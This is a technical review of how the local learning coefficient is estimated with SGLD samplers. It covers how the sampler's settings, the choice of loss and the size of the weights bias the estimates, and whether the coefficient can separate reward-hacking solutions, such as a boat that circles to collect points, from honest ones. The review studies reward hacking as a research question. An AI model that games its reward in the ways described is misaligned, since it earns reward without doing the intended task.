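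In another test, they rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, without changing its outputs. The estimate stayed the same, as the theory requires. However, they set the preconditioner by hand to match each rescaling, which largely undoes the rescaling, so the test doesn't show that an automatic preconditioner would do as well.

Where no exact answer exists, Lau and colleagues could still check whether the estimates differed in the expected direction. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to seek regions of low free energy, so it should find solutions with lower coefficients than ordinary gradient descent does. They trained a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters 80 times with each optimiser. The estimates were all around 1,000 and varied little between runs. As predicted, they were lower for entropy-SGD.

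### Which sampler, and whether rankings survive

Aoyagi's formula gives the minimum coefficient over all the best solutions, while Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient at a randomly chosen one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the formula's value is therefore only a lower bound for the coefficient at that solution. An estimate above it could be correct or an error.

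Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark that removes this ambiguity by generating solutions whose own coefficients they can compute. Their "special" solutions are the most degenerate, with the minimum coefficient, and the networks used for them have up to about 100 million parameters. Their "generic" solutions are less degenerate on average, and computing the coefficients of these solutions requires solving a growing series of integer optimisation problems, which limited the networks to about 10,000 parameters.

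The comparison covered five samplers: plain SGLD, versions of it preconditioned as in the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, and two that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. Each run took 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. All five samplers could bring the average relative error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million parameters, and narrower at 100 million. The results were less clear at 100,000 parameters.

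Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above *d*/2, the theoretical maximum. The Adam version's estimates get worse gradually. In a small transformer language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning.

To compare two solutions, it may be enough to rank their coefficients correctly. The benchmark measures this with an order preservation rate, the share of pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true coefficients. The two preconditioned samplers again did best on the larger models, and they ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to estimate the coefficients accurately. Biased estimates can therefore still show which of two networks has the lower coefficient.

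But most of the benchmark's pairs are easy to rank. The true coefficient grows roughly with the square of the layer width, and widths in the 10-million class run from 500 to 2,000, so the coefficients of two random networks can differ more than tenfold. A hack and an honest solution share one architecture, and their coefficients may differ by a few percent, so high order preservation across the benchmark doesn't show that the sampler can rank them.

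The bias also depends on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but underestimated λ at special ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions systematically overestimated λ at generic solutions and were closer to correct at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain the overestimate. Within a single architecture, both patterns would exaggerate the gap between a more and a less degenerate solution. If the same held for a matched pair, the estimates would still show which solution has the lower coefficient, but the estimated δλ would be too large and the odds calculated from it far too extreme. At this small scale, the two momentum samplers did best across both kinds of solution, so the recommended sampler is not always the best.

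### Why convergence theorems do not apply

Proofs that SGLD samples correctly usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. A quadratic loss satisfies this assumption, but Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that a deep linear network with N > 1 layers violates it, because its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. They also cite a theorem that the basic Langevin algorithm with a constant step size diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

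The loss a⁴ shows how both this theorem and the good results can be right. With nβ = 1,086 and η = 0.0001, the gradient part of one update is about −0.217a³. A chain at a = 4 jumps to about −9.9, then to about 200, and continues to diverge. But this happens only beyond about |a| = 3, and typical samples lie within 0.2 of the minimum, so a chain that starts at zero will almost never get that far in a run of realistic length.

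It is not known whether a network's chains stay in a similarly safe region. The theorem behind the estimator assumes samples from a bounded neighbourhood, but the Gaussian pull only makes distant settings less likely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the success of local sampling as an unexplained empirical fact.

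Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their coefficient, λ, always equals half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby set of best solutions, but in general λ can be lower. For example, two constraints fix the minimum of a⁴ + b⁴, so half the number is 1, but λ is 1/2. Tests on deep linear networks therefore can't show how well a sampler handles this kind of degeneracy. Furman and Lau acknowledge that the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unknown until mathematicians derive exact values for more cases.

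### Estimates on larger models

An estimate takes about as much computation as the same number of training steps. Lau and colleagues report that each deep linear network took less than 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and that some 600 runs took about 150 processor-hours. Training and measuring a transformer with 3.3 million parameters took about half an hour in total. Hitchcock and Hoogland needed about 15 minutes on a TPUv4, a Google accelerator chip, to follow one component of a small transformer through training.

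Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a model with a billion parameters. A sampling run of 4,000 steps on batches of 32 texts with 1,024 tokens each would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is just under two hours on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. Tuning the settings and repeating the chains would multiply this time several times. If every loss measurement needed newly generated answers, as it may in reinforcement learning, it would take longer still.

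Ji and colleagues cite the largest applications in this literature, to Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model of 9 billion. But they group the LLC with susceptibilities, related quantities that describe how parts of a model respond to changes in the data, so it is unclear from their account whether anyone has estimated the coefficient of a whole model at that scale. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe LLC-based work on language models of up to about 100 million parameters.

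Ji and colleagues tested the standard sampler on Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. At the usual localisation strength, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so an average over the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When they made the pull towards the checkpoint strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except that pull.

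They therefore measured one component at a time, for 144 components at 154 training checkpoints, and restricted sampling to a region where predictions stayed the same. They compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit that they had identified separately by altering components and observing how the model's answers changed. The median rank correlation between changes in a component's total curvature and changes in its causal effect was 0.51 across adjacent checkpoints, though much of it came from a trend shared across the whole model. This is the first comparison of such geometry with an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model, but the correlation concerns curvature, which is only the quadratic part of an LLC estimate.

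## How far sampler settings and the choice of loss change the estimate

An LLC estimate depends on the checkpoint, the sampler's settings and the loss. Poor choices of settings or loss can reverse which of two checkpoints appears simpler.

Published settings vary widely. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured small transformers that solve regression problems from examples in the prompt (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*). Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a transformer of the same kind and a small language model (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*). Lakkapragada (2025) measured several families of toy models (*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*).

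| Study | Model | nβ | γ | Step size | Chains × steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Regression transformer, 2.65 million parameters | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 8 × 4,000 | 1,024 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Regression transformer, 50,000 parameters | about 67 | about 67 | 0.0003 | 10 × 5,000 | 1,024 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Language model, 3 million parameters | about 22 | 100 or 200 | 0.001 | 20 × 200 | 100 |
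| Elliott and colleagues | Gridworld agent | 1,000 | 200 | 0.000001, preconditioned | 5 × 6,000 | 4,800 levels |
| Lakkapragada | Toy models | not listed | 1 to 5 | 0.00001 to 0.003 | 400 to 2,000 steps | not listed |

(For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in their text and 200 in their table. The values of 67 are conversions, because they report those settings multiplied by half the step size.)

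The localisation strength γ alone varies by a factor of 20,000. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which uses a similar sampler to measure how much each training example affects a model, sweeps γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 on a toy network.

Absolute values from different papers would not be comparable even if the settings matched. The estimator multiplies the loss by nβ, so doubling every reward changes the estimate exactly as doubling nβ would, although the true coefficient stays the same. An nβ of 1,000 applied to regret is thus not on the same scale as an nβ of 30 applied to squared error. The coefficient also depends on the architecture, so we cannot conclude that a language model is simpler than a gridworld agent because its estimate is lower.

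### Inverse temperature and localisation strength

Together, these two settings determine which directions in parameter space count. If the loss in one direction is c·a², perfect sampling gives that direction a contribution of

½ · c / (c + γ/(2nβ))

instead of the full ½. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature c is well above the cut-off γ/(2nβ), and hardly at all if it is well below. The cut-off is about 0.00017 with Carroll and colleagues' settings and 0.1 with Elliott and colleagues'. Raising γ or lowering nβ raises the cut-off and so lowers the estimate.

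Undercounting faint directions, those with small c, can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints. Suppose the first has ten directions with c = 10, the second has fourteen with c = 0.01, and all their other directions are free. Their true coefficients are 5 and 7. With a cut-off of 0.00017, the estimates are 5.0 and 6.9, in the right order. With a cut-off of 0.1, they are 4.95 and 0.64, so the second checkpoint looks much simpler than the first even though it is more complex.

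This bias probably explains a puzzling result of Lakkapragada's. He fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 and got estimates below the theoretical value of half the degree. His explanation is that limiting the inputs to an interval such as −0.5 to 0.5 lets different coefficients produce the same function. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. A likelier cause is faint curvature. If the inputs are spread evenly over that interval, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by *a* raises the mean squared error by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ · a², which is far below any practical cut-off. (Above degree 499, his 500 data points also leave some coefficients undetermined.)

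His results for low-rank linear networks are more encouraging. Theory predicts a coefficient of 100r − 0.5r² for rank r, and the corresponding terms of his fitted curve are 87.3r − 0.429r². The estimates were about 13% too low but changed with rank almost exactly as they should.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varies γ on a single trained model and reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate at several step sizes. If this means that each tenfold change in γ shifts the estimate by a similar amount, the estimate does not settle in any range of γ. This would happen if the curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Choosing γ then partly means choosing how weak a constraint can be and still count. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) similarly treats the radius within which its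 sampler stays as an index of the scale under study.

A high nβ brings the estimate closer to the theoretical limit but makes sampling harder. If nβ is a hundred times larger, the step size must be about a hundred times smaller. Even then, the random error from minibatches becomes ten times larger relative to the noise that the sampler adds deliberately, and restoring the balance takes a batch a hundred times larger. Hoogland and colleagues avoid this by basing nβ on the batch size m, as m/log m, instead of on the dataset size, which gives about 22 for their language model. The standard n/log n would give about 8 million for the 153.6 million sequences that Carroll and colleagues trained on.

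### Step size, chain length and batch size

Too large a step raises the estimate, and a short chain usually lowers it. A short chain also acts as a second form of localisation. At Carroll and colleagues' settings, the pull towards the checkpoint would take about four million steps to have its full effect, but their chains last 4,000. The samples stay near the checkpoint because the chain ends so soon, and γ, which sets the strength of the pull, has almost no influence.

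We can calculate the effect of chain length for an idealised chain without minibatch noise. By step 4,000, a direction with loss a²/10 has reached 70% of its full contribution, but one with loss a²/100 has reached only 11%. In an endless chain, both would contribute almost fully. But in Hoogland and colleagues' language-model chains, the pull toward the trained weights takes effect within about 20 of the 200 steps, so its strength, γ, greatly affects the estimate.

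Batch size seems to matter less, at least at low nβ. Hoogland and colleagues varied the minibatch size for their regression transformer and saw a negligible effect on the estimates. The result was the same whether they computed the recorded loss on the batch used for the gradient or on a fresh one. They also varied the size of the dataset the sampler drew batches from, and the estimates stayed constant above a certain size. These checks used an nβ of about 67, so they don't show that batch size is harmless at an nβ of 1,000, where minibatch noise has more influence. Regret is also noisier than ordinary losses, which is why Elliott and colleagues ran five chains instead of the usual four.

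### Calibration sweeps

Carroll and colleagues chose their settings by sweeping over step size and nβ on a few training runs and checkpoints. For each nβ, they plotted the estimate against the step size and looked for a plateau, a range where the step size made no difference. Some chains at the edges of the sweep diverged. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the highest nβ and then the largest step size, which allows shorter chains. Such a plateau is good evidence that the step size isn't distorting the estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is insensitive to nβ or γ.

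Carroll and colleagues checked whether the chains had settled by comparing the average over the first tenth of each chain after burn-in with the average over the last half. The difference was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The exceptions were mostly final checkpoints of models trained on few distinct regression problems. These models had memorised their problems, while models trained on many had learned a general method, so under-convergence affected the memorising solution more. The researchers still used the same settings for every checkpoint, as a compromise that allows a fair comparison.

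The same problem could arise with a matched pair of reward-hacking and honest checkpoints. Both need the same nβ and γ, since these determine which directions count toward the estimate. The step size and chain length can differ if needed for both chains to settle. Hoogland and colleagues advise checking settings on several checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints.

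They also reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve of estimates over training. For a matched pair, this could reduce random error in the difference between the two estimates, but it would not remove a bias that affects one checkpoint more than the other.

### Checkpoints that are not local minima

If a checkpoint is not at a local minimum of the loss, the sampler can improve the model. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, and a chain that reaches the nearby minimum, the estimate is roughly

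λ̂ ≈ λ − nβ · (loss at the checkpoint − loss at the nearby minimum)

where λ is the coefficient at that minimum. With nβ = 1,000, a checkpoint whose regret is 0.01 above the minimum gets an estimate that is 10 too low. With nβ = 30, the same gap lowers the estimate by only 0.3. A high nβ, which is better at a true minimum, makes this error worse.

If the checkpoint's regret is far enough above the minimum, the estimate is negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this can happen in practice, because ordinary training does not guarantee an exact minimum. A smaller gap is more dangerous because the estimate is too low but still positive, so it looks reasonable. For example, if λ is 40 and the regret is 0.02 above the minimum, the estimate at nβ = 1,000 is 20.

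A chain can also leave a genuine minimum for a better one, as Chen and colleagues found in their small superposition networks. Their estimates were close to the theoretical values at low-loss solutions, but at higher-loss solutions a badly chosen step size let the chain jump to a better solution, which produced negative estimates. They then chose separate step sizes for groups of solutions with similar loss, ran ten chains at each solution, and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the solution. Discarding these chains is sensible, though it could favour chains that explored little.

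Lau and colleagues explain that smaller steps or shorter chains keep the sampler from escaping, but it may then explore too little. A stronger pull toward the trained parameters, set by γ, also prevents escape, but if it overwhelms the gradient, the estimate no longer reflects the loss landscape. For chains that escape or diverge, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and gradually reducing the step size while lengthening the chain.

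Elliott and colleagues give a similar warning for regret. The sampler tends to train the agent when γ is low, nβ is high and the step size is small. If γ and nβ are both low and the step size is large, the policy can deteriorate until its regret is like that of a generic policy. If γ is high and nβ is low, the regret barely changes and noise dominates the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training, even far from a minimum, when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. These estimates tracked changes in what the models had learned, but they have no theory for why this works. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the coefficient of some other function, for which the checkpoint is a critical point. A stable estimate is therefore useful for following one model through training, but its stability doesn't justify using it in the free energy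 formula.

### Which loss to use for a hack and an honest solution

An honest checkpoint may not be at a local minimum of the loss when its coefficient is estimated on a proxy reward it could exploit. In the boat race, a small change to the parameters might make an honest boat hit a few more targets on its way to the finish, which would lower its proxy regret. A sampler that uses the game's points would then start training the boat to collect targets. If the maximum return is 1 and nearby parameters earn 0.02 more than the honest boat, the estimate at nβ = 1,000 is about 20 too low, and the honest solution looks simpler than it should.

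Using the intended reward can reverse the bias. If turning slightly towards the finish lowers the circling boat's regret under that reward, the sampler moves away from the hack towards lower regret, and the hack's estimate falls. Researchers could therefore find either solution "simpler" by choosing which reward to use.

Another option is to measure each checkpoint on its own training loss. A researcher might train the hack on the flawed reward and the honest solution on a repaired one, so that each is at least close to a minimum. But the two losses impose different constraints. In the twelve-digit task, the honest checkpoint could have a higher coefficient simply because the repaired checker penalises errors in ten more digits. The gap between the coefficients is then partly due to the checkers, and it cannot be used as δλ in the odds formula, which applies only when both solutions are measured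 on the same loss.

Both estimates must use the proxy regret if they are meant to show which solution training prefers. Before making an estimate, researchers could continue training the honest checkpoint on the proxy reward. If its reward stops improving and it remains honest, it is probably close to a minimum. If it turns into a hack without crossing any barrier, it has no coefficient under that loss, and researchers can predict that training would leave the honest solution without comparing coefficients.

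The hack and the honest solution can both earn full reward under the two-digit checker. The comparison is cleanest when they do, because the sampler then cannot improve on either one.

Hoogland and colleagues compared two versions of a loss that have the same average over all possible data. One averaged the error over every prefix of a prompt. The other, which fits the theory better, used prompts of varying length. The checkpoints had the same order of estimated complexity under both versions, and the estimates were nearly identical except at the final checkpoint. A proxy reward and an intended reward generally have different averages, so this result gives little reason to expect the same ranking under those two rewards.

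### How weight norms can create a false gap

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can change the estimate, even though it leaves the true coefficient unchanged. The sampler adds noise to the raw parameters and pulls them toward the checkpoint with a strength that depends on their distance from it, measured in those same parameters. Rescaling the weights therefore changes how much the same noise and pull affect the network's behaviour.

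Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs, so doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer can leave the network's output unchanged. Each weight must then move twice as far to have the same effect, so the curvature c falls to a quarter. In the formula for one direction, this is equivalent to quadrupling γ.

Suppose that two checkpoints compute the same function and have 100 such directions. In one checkpoint, c is 0.1. In the other, the weights are twice as large and c is 0.025. The true coefficient is 50 for both. With a cut-off of 0.1, the estimates are 25 and 10, a gap of 15 that comes entirely from the size of the weights. With a cut-off of 0.00017, they are 49.9 and 49.7. (Both cases assume chains long enough to settle, and larger weights also make that slower.)

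This matters for reward hacking because two checkpoints may have different weight norms for reasons unrelated to the hack, such as longer training or a different penalty on large weights. If the hack has the larger weights, it can appear simpler than the honest solution when it is not.

Preconditioning can reduce the problem, but Furman and Lau tested this only with a preconditioner set by hand. A more direct check would rescale one checkpoint to match the other's weight norms, without changing its outputs, and repeat the estimate. If the gap changes substantially, it is at least partly an artefact of the coordinates. Repeating the comparison over a range of γ would also help, since a gap that appears only at high values may come from faint directions in one of the checkpoints.

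### A stress test on small networks

An informal experiment posted on a web forum in 2026 suggests that a change in the estimate can be hard to interpret even in a very simple network. The experiment used the kind of superposition network that Chen and colleagues had studied. In the textbook pattern, the effective rank of the weight matrix, a measure of how many dimensions it uses, stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00.

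Only about a quarter of 20 training runs, identical except for their random seed, showed this pattern. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the estimate also changed when there was no jump. At a lower sparsity, where more input features were active at once, the network kept only two features and went through no transition, yet the estimate drifted about three times as much as at the usual sparsity.

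The experiment is small and unreviewed, and it covers one tiny architecture. The comparison of drift is also confounded, because changing the sparsity changes the loss and its scale, which could by itself cause some of the extra drift at a fixed nβ. The variation between seeds doesn't have this problem, since those runs shared one configuration. That variation is a good reason to train several hacks and several honest solutions, because the gap between one checkpoint of each kind could be no larger than the gap between two hacks.

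## A reinforcement-learning measurement in a gridworld: corner-seeking and goal-seeking policies

Elliott and colleagues made the closest available measurement by comparing corner-seeking and goal-seeking policies in a small grid. But corner-seeking is not a reward hack, and part of the gap between the two policies could come from using regret as the loss.

### The grid and the training

The environment is a simplified version of one called "cheese in the corner". The grid is 13 squares by 13, with walls along the border, which leaves 11 by 11 open squares. A mouse starts on one open square and a piece of cheese lies on another. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it runs into a wall. Reaching the cheese on step T ends the episode and earns a return of γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor. Running out of time earns nothing. (This discount γ is unrelated to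 the sampler's localisation strength, which has the same letter in earlier sections.)

The mixing parameter α is the probability that the mouse and the cheese both start on random squares. Otherwise, the cheese is in the top-left corner and only the mouse's position is random. Moving up and left is therefore always correct when α = 0. At α = 1, the corner has no special role, and agents do not go through a corner-seeking stage. The main runs used α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98.

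The agent is a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, with about 200,000 parameters by a count from its published architecture. It receives the whole grid as input and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms. In each update, the agent plays 9,600 levels in parallel for 64 moves each. The algorithm then makes each move it took more likely, in proportion to the discounted reward that followed. The update direction is

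(1/B) · Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢ,≥ₜ · ∇ log π_w(aᵢ,ₜ | sᵢ,ₜ)

where B is the number of levels, π_w(a | s) is the probability of move a in situation s, and rᵢ,≥ₜ is the discounted reward in level i from step t onwards. Only the cheese pays, so an episode that misses it contributes nothing and the agent learns entirely from its successes. A run lasts 5 billion moves, or 8,138 updates, and takes about three hours on one graphics card.

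Because there are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, Elliott and colleagues could calculate a policy's regret exactly instead of estimating it from sampled episodes.

### Phases of the policy

The agent does not improve smoothly. Its regret stays almost constant for long periods, which Elliott and colleagues call phases, and drops quickly between them. Most of the main runs went through three phases:

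- **Phase 1:** The agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the mouse and the cheese are.
- **Phase 2b:** The agent takes a shortest path to the corner, and chooses one that passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on the way.
- **Phase 3:** The agent takes a shortest path to the cheese wherever it is, which is optimal.

Phase 2b is the corner-seeking policy, and phase 3 is the goal-seeking policy. A rarer intermediate policy heads for the cheese in only half of the possible arrangements.

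To detect phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues represent a policy as a single list containing four probabilities for each of the 14,520 situations. Each phase is a region in the space of such lists. They count an agent as being in a phase if its distance from that region is below 15% of the largest possible distance. For thresholds from 8% to 16%, the time between entering phases 2b and 3 stays within 25% of its value at 15%, while the time between entering phases 1 and 2b changes by up to 43%. Above 16%, the method detects phase 2b too early because the threshold exceeds the distance between phases 1 and 2b.

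The timing of the first transition is surprisingly regular. The number of updates between phases 1 and 2b is close to

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h

where h = 1/(1 − discount) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. This formula explains 99.3% of the variance, with a worst error of about 9%. For the main runs, it gives about 990 updates. A longer horizon delays the transition, plausibly because the moves that a phase 1 agent wastes against the walls then cost it less.

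### The estimates

Elliott and colleagues repeated the main run with 25 random seeds and detected all three phases in 23 of the runs. The estimated coefficient rose sharply at each transition, just as regret fell.

| Phase | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation | Effective dimensionality (2λ̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random up or left) | 28.4 | 5.7 | 57 |
| 2b (corner-seeking) | 126.2 | 47.0 | 252 |
| 3 (goal-seeking) | 328.7 | 85.2 | 657 |

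Even the goal-seeking policy's effective dimensionality is only about 0.3% of the parameter count. Each of the five sampling chains took about an hour, so measuring one checkpoint took longer than training the agent.

An earlier version of the study used different training settings, with α = 0.68 and a discount of 0.975. Its means were 30.9, 106.8 and 561.5. The order is the same and the means for the first two phases are similar, but the goal-seeking estimate is 70% higher, so the order seems more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

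Within phase 3, the estimate slowly fell while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that gradient descent was moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. Another possible cause is that the network became more certain of its moves. It always gives every move some probability, so it never quite reaches zero regret, but more training can make the correct moves more probable. Noise in the weights is then less likely to change those moves, so the estimate would fall even if the agent still used the same method. Either way, a checkpoint from late in a phase can look simpler than an early one, so a comparison of a hack with an honest solution should allow for how long each has been stable.

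### Why corner-seeking is not reward hacking

The reward in this grid has no flaw, because training rewards the agent for reaching the cheese, which is what the designers want. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used the original version of the environment, which has mazes instead of an open grid, to study a different failure called goal misgeneralisation. An agent with this failure remains capable in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. This can happen when the right and wrong goals call for the same behaviour in almost every training level. The researchers call the wrong goal a "proxy goal", but it is not a proxy reward, since training never rewards the agent for reaching the corner.

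A reward hack usually collects more of the training reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes hacks as surprising ways of getting reward without better true performance. By contrast, the corner-seeking agent gives up reward. It always succeeds when the cheese is in the corner. But when both positions are random, the cheese lies on the mouse's way to the corner in only 29% of levels. With the main settings, an ideal corner-seeker would earn an average return of 0.49, and an ideal goal-seeker 0.86. (Elliott and colleagues do not give these two figures. They come from a separate calculation over all positions.)

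The free energy formula favours corner-seeking only when data are scarce. This limit does not apply to a hack like the circling boat.

The goal-seeking agent behaves like the corner-seeking one when the cheese is in the corner, and it also responds correctly when the cheese is elsewhere. Its higher coefficient is unsurprising given this extra skill. The gridworld result therefore gives some support to the idea that dropping a skill lowers the coefficient, but little information about hacks that don't drop a skill.

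Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be nearly optimal on average if levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one are rare enough. In their mazes, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. They also tested methods in which an adversary chooses training levels where the agent's regret is high. A corner-seeking agent has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels. With these methods, agents learned to seek the cheese even when only 1% of the original levels had it away from the corner.

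The remedy depends on the reward being correct in the levels where the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in just such cases. An agent that has found a way to earn full reward in every level has no regret under that reward, so the adversary has no high-regret levels to select. In the boat example, the adversary would look for courses where circling scores badly, and these may not be the courses where the boat fails to finish.

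### Could the limit on regret explain the gap?

Since nβ was 1,000, dividing an estimate by 1,000 gives the average regret added during sampling. This calculation, which is not in the study, gives 0.03 for phase 1, 0.13 for corner-seeking agents and 0.33 for goal-seeking ones. No episode can return more than 1, so 0.33 is a large loss, equal to 38% of what an ideal goal-seeker earns. These estimates therefore describe a neighbourhood in which the agent often fails, whereas the definition uses a tolerance that shrinks to zero.

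Regret also has an upper limit. The sampler cannot remove more return than the agent earns, so the maximum estimate is lower for agents that start with high regret. Elliott and colleagues point out that the usual loss for language models has no such limit.

The table gives this limit for ideal versions of the three policies. The returns and limits come from one separate calculation over all positions. Real agents will differ somewhat from the ideal ones.

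| Policy | Return before sampling | Average return during sampling | Maximum possible λ̂ | Mean λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 351 | 28.4 |
| Corner-seeking | 0.49 | 0.36 | 490 | 126.2 |
| Goal-seeking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 864 | 328.7 |

The concern is reasonable because the limits rise in the same order as the estimates, but they differ too little to explain the whole gap between the estimates. If the sampler had destroyed the same share of return in every phase, the goal-seeking estimate would be about 1.8 times the corner-seeking one, but it is 2.6 times as high.

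The factor of 1.8 also covers the possibility that an agent with more return to lose has a steeper loss in every direction, which would make nearly flat directions add more to the estimate. In the quadratic approximation, making the loss 1.8 times steeper can raise the estimate by a factor of at most 1.8. Dividing the goal-seeking estimate by 1.8 still leaves about 187, well above 126.

The goal-seeking agents do not seem to have collapsed into generic policies either. During sampling they still earned about 0.53 on average, more than an ideal corner-seeker earns undisturbed, though a few individual chains could have collapsed. If saturation is a problem, it probably affects the goal-seeking estimate most, because those agents lost the largest share of their return. Correcting for it would widen the gap.

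Elliott and colleagues also tested whether the LLC estimate is just a linear function of regret. For each run, they calculated how much the estimate changed per unit of regret between phases 1 and 2b, and subtracted the same ratio for phases 2b and 3. If the relationship were linear, the difference would average zero. Across the 23 runs with all three phases, the average differed significantly from zero (t = 4.74 with 22 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.0001).

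This is strong evidence that the relationship is not exactly linear, though it is not far from linear. With the ideal returns above, a line through the means for phases 1 and 3 predicts about 110 for corner-seeking agents, and the actual mean is 126. A limit on regret could also produce a curve, so the test does not rule out such a limit. On these data alone, regret could predict most of the variation in the estimate between phases.

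Growth in the weights cannot explain the jumps in the estimate. The norm of the weights rose steadily from about 70 to 77 during training, with no jumps at the transitions, and larger weights tend to lower the estimate rather than raise it. The growth might account for part of the estimate's slow fall within phase 3.

A different bias could make the corner-seeking policy look too simple, because its checkpoints may not be at a local minimum. When the mouse is just to the left of the cheese, for example, a corner-seeking agent moves it away from the cheese, but a slightly higher probability of moving right would increase the agent's return. Unless that change hurts the agent elsewhere, the sampler can find better parameters nearby, which lowers the estimate.

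This bias could plausibly account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. To explain the whole gap, the sampler would have to recover about 0.2 of regret, more than half the difference between the two ideal policies. It would then be training the agent, which Elliott and colleagues chose their settings to avoid.

Repeating the estimates at a higher nβ would be a useful check. At nβ = 10,000, an estimate of 329 would correspond to an added regret of only 0.033, so the limit should hardly matter. Keeping the minibatch noise in proportion would require batches about ten times larger, which would increase the time per checkpoint from five hours to about 50.

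### Estimates at equal regret

The best evidence against the regret explanation comes from measuring the same agents on a different loss. Elliott and colleagues repeated the estimates with α = 0, so the sampler used only levels with the cheese in the corner. In those levels, corner-seeking and goal-seeking agents both take a shortest path to the cheese, so both have essentially zero regret. Their estimates also have the same limit, and the sampler has no room to improve on either agent.

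This is the closest available match to a hack and an honest solution that earn equal reward. The two policies earn the same reward on these levels, just as the two-digit checker gives the same score to a correct twelve-digit answer and to one that is right only in its final digits.

The earlier version of the study gives averages for 23 agents trained with α = 0.68:

| Phase | Mean λ̂ at α = 0 | Standard deviation |
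|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6 | 5.8 |
| 2b (corner-seeking) | 102.5 | 34.1 |
| 3 (goal-seeking) | 245.7 | 149.2 |

(The study labels the last column as variances, but it uses the symbol for a standard deviation.)

The goal-seeking mean is still more than twice the corner-seeking mean, although regret is the same. The mean estimate also more than doubles from phase 1 to phase 2b, even though the maximum possible estimate on these levels is only about 9% higher for an ideal corner-seeker than for an ideal phase 1 agent. So regret alone cannot explain the differences between phases.

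The gap probably arises because the goal-seeking agent relies on finding the cheese even when it is in the corner. Noise in the weights can disrupt this and send the mouse the wrong way. The corner-seeking agent can move up and left almost regardless of where the cheese is, so noise has less to disrupt. Nobody has tested this explanation by examining the networks' internals.

The weakness of the α = 0 result is its noise. The standard deviation for goal-seeking agents is 149, compared with 40 when the same version of the study measured them on their training levels. If the 23 agents are independent and the standard deviations describe differences between them, the gap of 143 has a standard error of about 32. The difference in means is then unlikely to be chance. (This is a rough calculation from the published averages. A better test would compare the two phases within each run.)

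The result is much less reliable for a single pair of agents. Assuming normal distributions, a randomly chosen goal-seeking agent would have a lower estimate than a randomly chosen corner-seeking one about 17% of the time, or only about 2% of the time with the November estimates on the training levels. Comparing one hack with one honest solution at equal reward could therefore easily give the wrong order, even if hacks were simpler on average by as much as in this grid.

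Elliott and colleagues became more cautious about the α = 0 result. In the conclusion of the earlier version, they cited it as a sign that the LLC captures changes in the underlying algorithm and not just in performance, but they removed that claim from the November conclusion. In an appendix, they now describe the transition as often visible, either as a spike in the estimate or as a sudden change in its slope, and note that the estimates vary much more within and between runs. They think better sampler settings might help but have not tried to find them.

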